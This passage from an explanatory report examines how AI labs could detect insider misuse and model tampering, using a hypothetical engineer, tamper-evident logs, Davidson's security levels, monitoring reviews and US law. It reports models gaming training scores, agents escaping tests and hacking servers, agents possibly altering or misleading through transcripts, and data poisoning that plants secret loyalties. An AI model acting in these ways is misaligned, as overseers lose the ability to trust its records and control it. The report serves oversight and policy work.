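Frontier labs already save and use checkpoints. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was gaming its training scores, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

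Anthropic is also working on a way to check the model in use instead of the stored file. According to its *Previous goals*, sophisticated attackers may one day try to modify its models after training, and the company wants to verify that an answer came from a particular set of weights. By October it had a prototype running on its live service. While developing the prototype, the company began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems. The signing has caught one rare, harmless error. A check like this could expose Ruben's swap even if he had falsified the file's hash, but like a hash check, it could miss an edited system prompt.

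### Stored conversations with internal models

The best evidence of private use is in transcripts, and labs already store enormous numbers of them. The text takes up little space. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents generated for the Navier–Stokes problem would take up about half a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Searching records is harder than storing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for tests in which its models had reached the open internet. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across this set only in August, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI. Anthropic had kept the transcripts all along but had no complete list of where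 to look until it had to share its records. It then searched the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier in two stages. The first stage looked for simple signs such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed.

To catch Ruben, the lab would also have to link each transcript to a project. Software could then check whether someone who works on refusal training has any reason to probe another company's servers.

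Staff who run the recording system could delete or alter transcripts, and the agents themselves might too. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that models still seem fairly bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, but that this helps only if the models can't interfere with the records. He recommends protecting the systems that record and display agents' work like security-critical infrastructure. He also recommends treating transcripts as untrusted, since an agent could write something in them to mislead readers.

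### How a log can reveal tampering

Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that nobody can overwrite, such as drives that accept each piece of data only once. Another method is to chain the entries together with hashes. The lab computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hash of entry 2 = H(entry 2, hash of entry 1)

hash of entry 3 = H(entry 3, hash of entry 2)

If somebody changes entry 2, its hash changes, and so does every later one. But a person who controls the whole log can recompute the later hashes so that the chain still looks consistent.

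An outsider can prevent this by keeping a single hash. Suppose the lab sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every night. Ruben runs his fine-tune on Tuesday, and on Friday a friend on the logging team deletes the entry and recomputes the chain. The new chain doesn't produce the hash the auditor received on Tuesday night. The auditor learns nothing about the jobs, because a hash doesn't reveal the data behind it. Even if the chief executive ordered the logging team to stop, there would be a gap in the nightly hashes.

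An auditor with a full copy of the log can also search it and recover deleted entries, but the lab has to trust them with its plans. A compromise is to arrange the hashes in a tree. The lab can then prove that an entry is in the log by revealing that entry and a few hashes, about 22 for a year of jobs on the Meta clusters.

Similar logs already protect the web. Companies that issue certificates, which browsers use to verify a website's identity, enter them in public logs. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that lack proof of submission. The logs contain billions of entries, so a lab's job log would be small by comparison.

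Chaining protects a log entry only after the lab has written it. It can't correct an entry that misstates a job's purpose or reveal a job that nobody logged. A power meter on each chip, run by another team, would help reveal unlogged jobs. If a chip drew full power from 3:00 to 3:30 but is listed as idle in the log, somebody left out a job. Because the comparison covers one chip at a time, the cluster's normal losses wouldn't hide even a small fine-tune.

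### Davidson's three levels of security

In Forethought's research note of January 2026, Tom Davidson describes three levels of protection against secret loyalties. He calls the lowest Plan C and the highest Plan A. The last column applies them to Ruben:

| Level | What the lab does | What Ruben could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C | Audits the trained model | Replace the audited model or its prompt |
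| Plan B | Also prevents swaps | Add examples that nobody tracks to the training data |
| Plan A | Also tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way | Submit examples that look innocent |

Davidson suspected that frontier labs were at Plan C. He would devote only about 5% of additional research effort to that level, because preventing swaps is a job for security engineers rather than machine-learning researchers.

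Davidson considers Plan B a temporary measure and expects it will ultimately fail to reliably prevent catastrophic poisoning. Under Plan A, the lab can filter out poisoned data before training or keep all the data to guide later audits. An attacker with access to a partly trained model might still tailor harmless-looking data to it, so he suggests that labs trace and vet the origin of any data generated during training before accepting it.

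Davidson thinks labs will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could cause a catastrophe, because very capable AI could help build the tracking system. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, he expects them to have reached only Plan B. That exception matters now because Anthropic says in its published safety roadmap that its models might fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

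Even Plan A wouldn't stop Ruben from running a model for himself or fine-tuning a private copy, because all three levels protect only widely used models.

### What the labs say they do

Anthropic's roadmap includes a goal close to the records described here. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Its current monitoring covers mainly models, so this would extend similar scrutiny to employees. The published summary of the goal doesn't mention an outside copy of the records. Another goal, due in July 2027, is to harden the company's systems against attempts to compromise its weights and training.

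Anthropic also no longer routinely compares a sample of its post-training data and scoring rules with the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It ended the routine checks because they had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That seems reasonable for obvious violations, but a 1% sample would contain only two or three of 250 poisoned examples, and examples that briefly praise a company wouldn't violate the document.

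In October, METR reviewed the chapter of Anthropic's August risk report that covers monitoring of internal use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that the company left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the monitoring might miss a misaligned model, it is unlikely to be better at detecting misuse by employees, which it isn't designed to find.

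The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents. This monitoring, too, looks for misbehaving agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), the researchers could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and found several new weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI told METR it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't verified this.

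METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment involving Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes, which is different from the risk that staff might misuse the agents.

Outsiders are gaining more access to internal records. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. But the company can still keep evidence private. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers.

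The six evaluators work on hardware that Anthropic provides. Unless they keep their own hashes or copies of the records, they would have trouble telling whether somebody had altered a record before they read it.

### Slower research, privacy and the power of monitors

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures would slow researchers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some idea of the disruption. To strengthen its defences, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work. The effort covered far more than record-keeping, so a job log alone should take much less work. A complete data ledger might not take much less, because it affects every team involved in training.

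Privacy is a stronger objection to storing conversations than to storing job logs and signed checkpoints, which contain little personal information. Employees may ask a model about an illness or a dispute with their manager, or have it help them write a complaint to a regulator. If executives can read those conversations, staff may become less willing to report wrongdoing, and such reports are one of the few checks on executives. A lab can reduce the harm by having software scan every conversation and letting people open only flagged transcripts, for a stated reason.

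The keepers of a central record could also abuse the power it gives them, as ByteDance's auditors did. A lab should therefore log every search of the records and have a separate team review that log. Other employees can also know how the defences work. Anthropic removes details of its protections from the public roadmap, partly to keep them from attackers, but gives the full version to all full-time employees. The full version helps honest staff notice when the company falls short, but someone like Ruben could also learn from it what to avoid.

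## What the law forbids and what outsiders are told

Better records would show a lab what Ruben did, but not whether he had committed a crime or whether the lab would have to tell anyone outside.

### Permission to use a computer and the reason for using it

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Among other things, it criminalises obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. An outside hacker has no authorisation, but for years courts disagreed about whether the law also covered employees who used their access for a purpose their employer forbade.

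The Supreme Court settled most of that disagreement on 3 June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database, using the computer in his patrol car. He had valid credentials, but his department allowed searches only for police work.

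The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not broken this law. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a briefing for Congress, explains that the case depended on the meaning of the word "so". A person exceeds their access by obtaining information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" covers any limit on the circumstances in which a person may obtain the information, including a rule about purpose. The majority thought it meant only "by using a computer". Under this provision, it is therefore not a crime for an employee to open a folder they are allowed to open, even for a bad reason, but it is a crime to open one that is off limits to them.

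Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared using a computer to entering land, where someone with permission to enter a field for one purpose trespasses by entering it for another. On that view, Ruben's private use would be a crime if the lab let him use its models only for work.

The majority left open whether the limits of a person's access depend only on technical barriers, such as passwords, or also on written rules. In the Congressional Research Service's example, an employee who plays solitaire despite a general rule that computers are for work commits no crime, but one who opens a games folder that the company has put off limits without locking it conceivably does. A lab might therefore have a stronger case against Ruben if its policy barred his whole team from the helpful-only model than if it only told them to use the model for work.

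### Davis Lu's kill switch

Permission to use a system is much less of a defence for someone who damages it. Davis Lu was a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio, which cut his responsibilities and his access in 2018. He then planted code that crashed its servers, deleted colleagues' profiles, and wrote a "kill switch" to lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The switch was triggered when the company dismissed him on 9 September 2019, and it affected thousands of users around the world.

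A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of causing intentional damage to protected computers, a crime that carries up to ten years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer’s Computer Systems and Deleting Data*. A judge sentenced him to four years that August, according to *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio.

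This offence is in the same act as the one in Van Buren's case, but it depends on whether the person had permission to cause the damage, not on whether he had permission to use the computer. The act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Lu's crashes affected availability, but for a backdoor to qualify as damage, it would have to count as an impairment to integrity.

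### How this applies to Ruben

Ruben's share analysis is probably not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because his job lets him run the helpful-only model and a bad motive alone doesn't make that use a crime. The same applies to his private fine-tune if he is allowed to load the checkpoint and start training jobs. Either could be a crime if he bypassed a technical barrier, for instance by signing in as a colleague. Joshua Armbrust had already resigned when he mined cryptocurrency on Digital River's accounts, so he no longer had permission to use them.

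The private hacking is illegal whatever the lab allows, because the company Ruben has bet against never let him into its computers.

Other federal laws might cover some of what the hacking law leaves out. The Congressional Research Service mentions trade secret theft and wire fraud, which includes using the internet to deprive someone of money or property by deceit. A prosecutor could argue that Ruben took computing time dishonestly or copied valuable weights for his own profit. But his fine-tune cost the lab about $13, and the weights never left its machines.

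Tampering is closer to what Lu did. A prosecutor could argue that Ruben's examples impaired the model's integrity, and that permission to edit a dataset doesn't include permission to corrupt it. Ruben could answer that adding examples is his job and that the model works well. Banerjee and Aarne think that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved, and that prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases. But as far as they know, applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to employees who subvert models through their authorised access "remains legally untested".

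Intent would also be harder to prove than in Lu's case. Lu named his kill switch after himself and searched the internet for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly. Ruben's examples would look like ordinary training data that happened to praise one company. A chief executive might claim that the company had authorised the change.

Regardless of any of this, the lab can dismiss Ruben, as Van Buren's department dismissed him, or sue for breach of contract, as ByteDance sued its intern.

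### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose some of their risks and incidents. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The earlier example, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need only 1.2 × 10^24, so the laws wouldn't cover it. Banerjee and Aarne's five-trillion-weight model would need up to 3 × 10^27. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

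The details come from the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
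| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

Each state requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". This is the closest any of these laws comes to a rule about insiders. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models. Companies normally send state officials a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months.

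The framework only has to describe what the company does, and no particular level of protection is required. A lab could apparently comply while stating, as Anthropic has, that its defences don't aim to stop sophisticated insiders. But it must follow its framework, and it can't make materially false statements about doing so. If a lab promised monitoring and didn't carry it out, as the FTC accused Uber of doing, California could fine it up to $1 million per violation. In Illinois the limit rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

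### Whether a lab would have to report misuse or tampering

The three states define a reportable incident, which they call a critical safety incident, in the same four ways:

- Someone accesses, changes or removes a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
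- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

A lab that discovered Ruben's share analysis or his private copy wouldn't have to report it, because nobody was hurt. His hacking would be reportable only if it reached the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Even then, the lab could argue that it didn't qualify, because the definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, and Ruben was directing the model.

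The same is true of a backdoor that has injured nobody. Under the first definition, an unauthorised change to the weights isn't reportable until it causes death or injury. The fourth definition requires no injury, so it might apply to a model with a broad secret loyalty that hid its actions from the lab's monitors. It almost certainly wouldn't apply to a model that slightly favours one company. If auditors exposed the loyalty in a test designed to reveal it, the lab could argue that the exception for tests applied.

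The answer would be the same even if Ruben's slant cost investors money. Under California and Illinois law, a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property.

New York's law was originally broader. According to the National Law Review, the version the governor first signed required developers to disclose incidents including unauthorised use of a frontier model. That could have included a private run, but only if the run provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The legislature then replaced that version with one much closer to California's.

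The public may learn little about an incident even when a lab reports it, because all three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. Officials will instead publish anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The audits in Illinois may reveal more. From 2028, each large developer has to hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls, and the company then publishes the report with redactions. The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, not whether anyone has tampered with a model. The auditor could notice that staff approve every request for weights without reading it, but only if the framework promises a proper review. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee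 described a draft of California's law that would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The act's duties for such models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under the code, developers of the most capable models name insiders among the threats they defend against, vet staff who could reach unreleased weights, and generally bring in outside evaluators. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights. An insider's tampering might qualify as a breach even if it injured nobody, which would make the code stricter on this point than the state laws.

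### Protection for staff who speak up

If a lab doesn't have to disclose abuse, outsiders may hear about it only from its staff. In California and Illinois, a frontier developer can't punish certain employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the state's AI law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

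Large developers also have to accept anonymous reports internally and give the person who made a report monthly updates. Officers and directors see these reports each quarter, but the company doesn't have to show an officer or director a report that accuses them. In California, an employee who sues has to show that their disclosure probably contributed to their punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

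The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A post-training engineer who noticed 30 agents running in Ruben's name might not qualify, and the definition doesn't mention contractors. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law, but Ruben's share analysis may not violate any law.

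This gap matters less when the suspect is an engineer like Ruben than when it is the chief executive. A lab would presumably want to know that an engineer was misusing its models, so a colleague would have little reason to fear reporting him. Someone who accused the chief executive of planting a loyalty in a model would have much more to fear, but also a better claim to protection, because a loyalty that could help one person seize power is easier to present as a catastrophic danger.

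None of the protected routes leads to a journalist or to an independent evaluator such as METR.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom it accused of mishandling confidential information. The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

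Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job and that he received no further explanation.

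Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no specific reasons.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had allowed them to share, and neither is public. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator.

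California's law might not have helped them even if their account is correct. As safety researchers, they may well have been covered employees, but the law doesn't protect disclosures to METR. They would have had a stronger claim if they had taken a concern about catastrophic risk to the attorney general, though an official might have been less able than METR to judge the technical details.

A lab needs to enforce confidentiality, because an employee who can freely send internal documents to outsiders can also send them to a competitor or a foreign government. But an evaluator who hears only what the company has cleared will find it harder to learn of abuse that the company would rather not disclose. The three researchers wrote in their letter that they feared how OpenAI had communicated their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.
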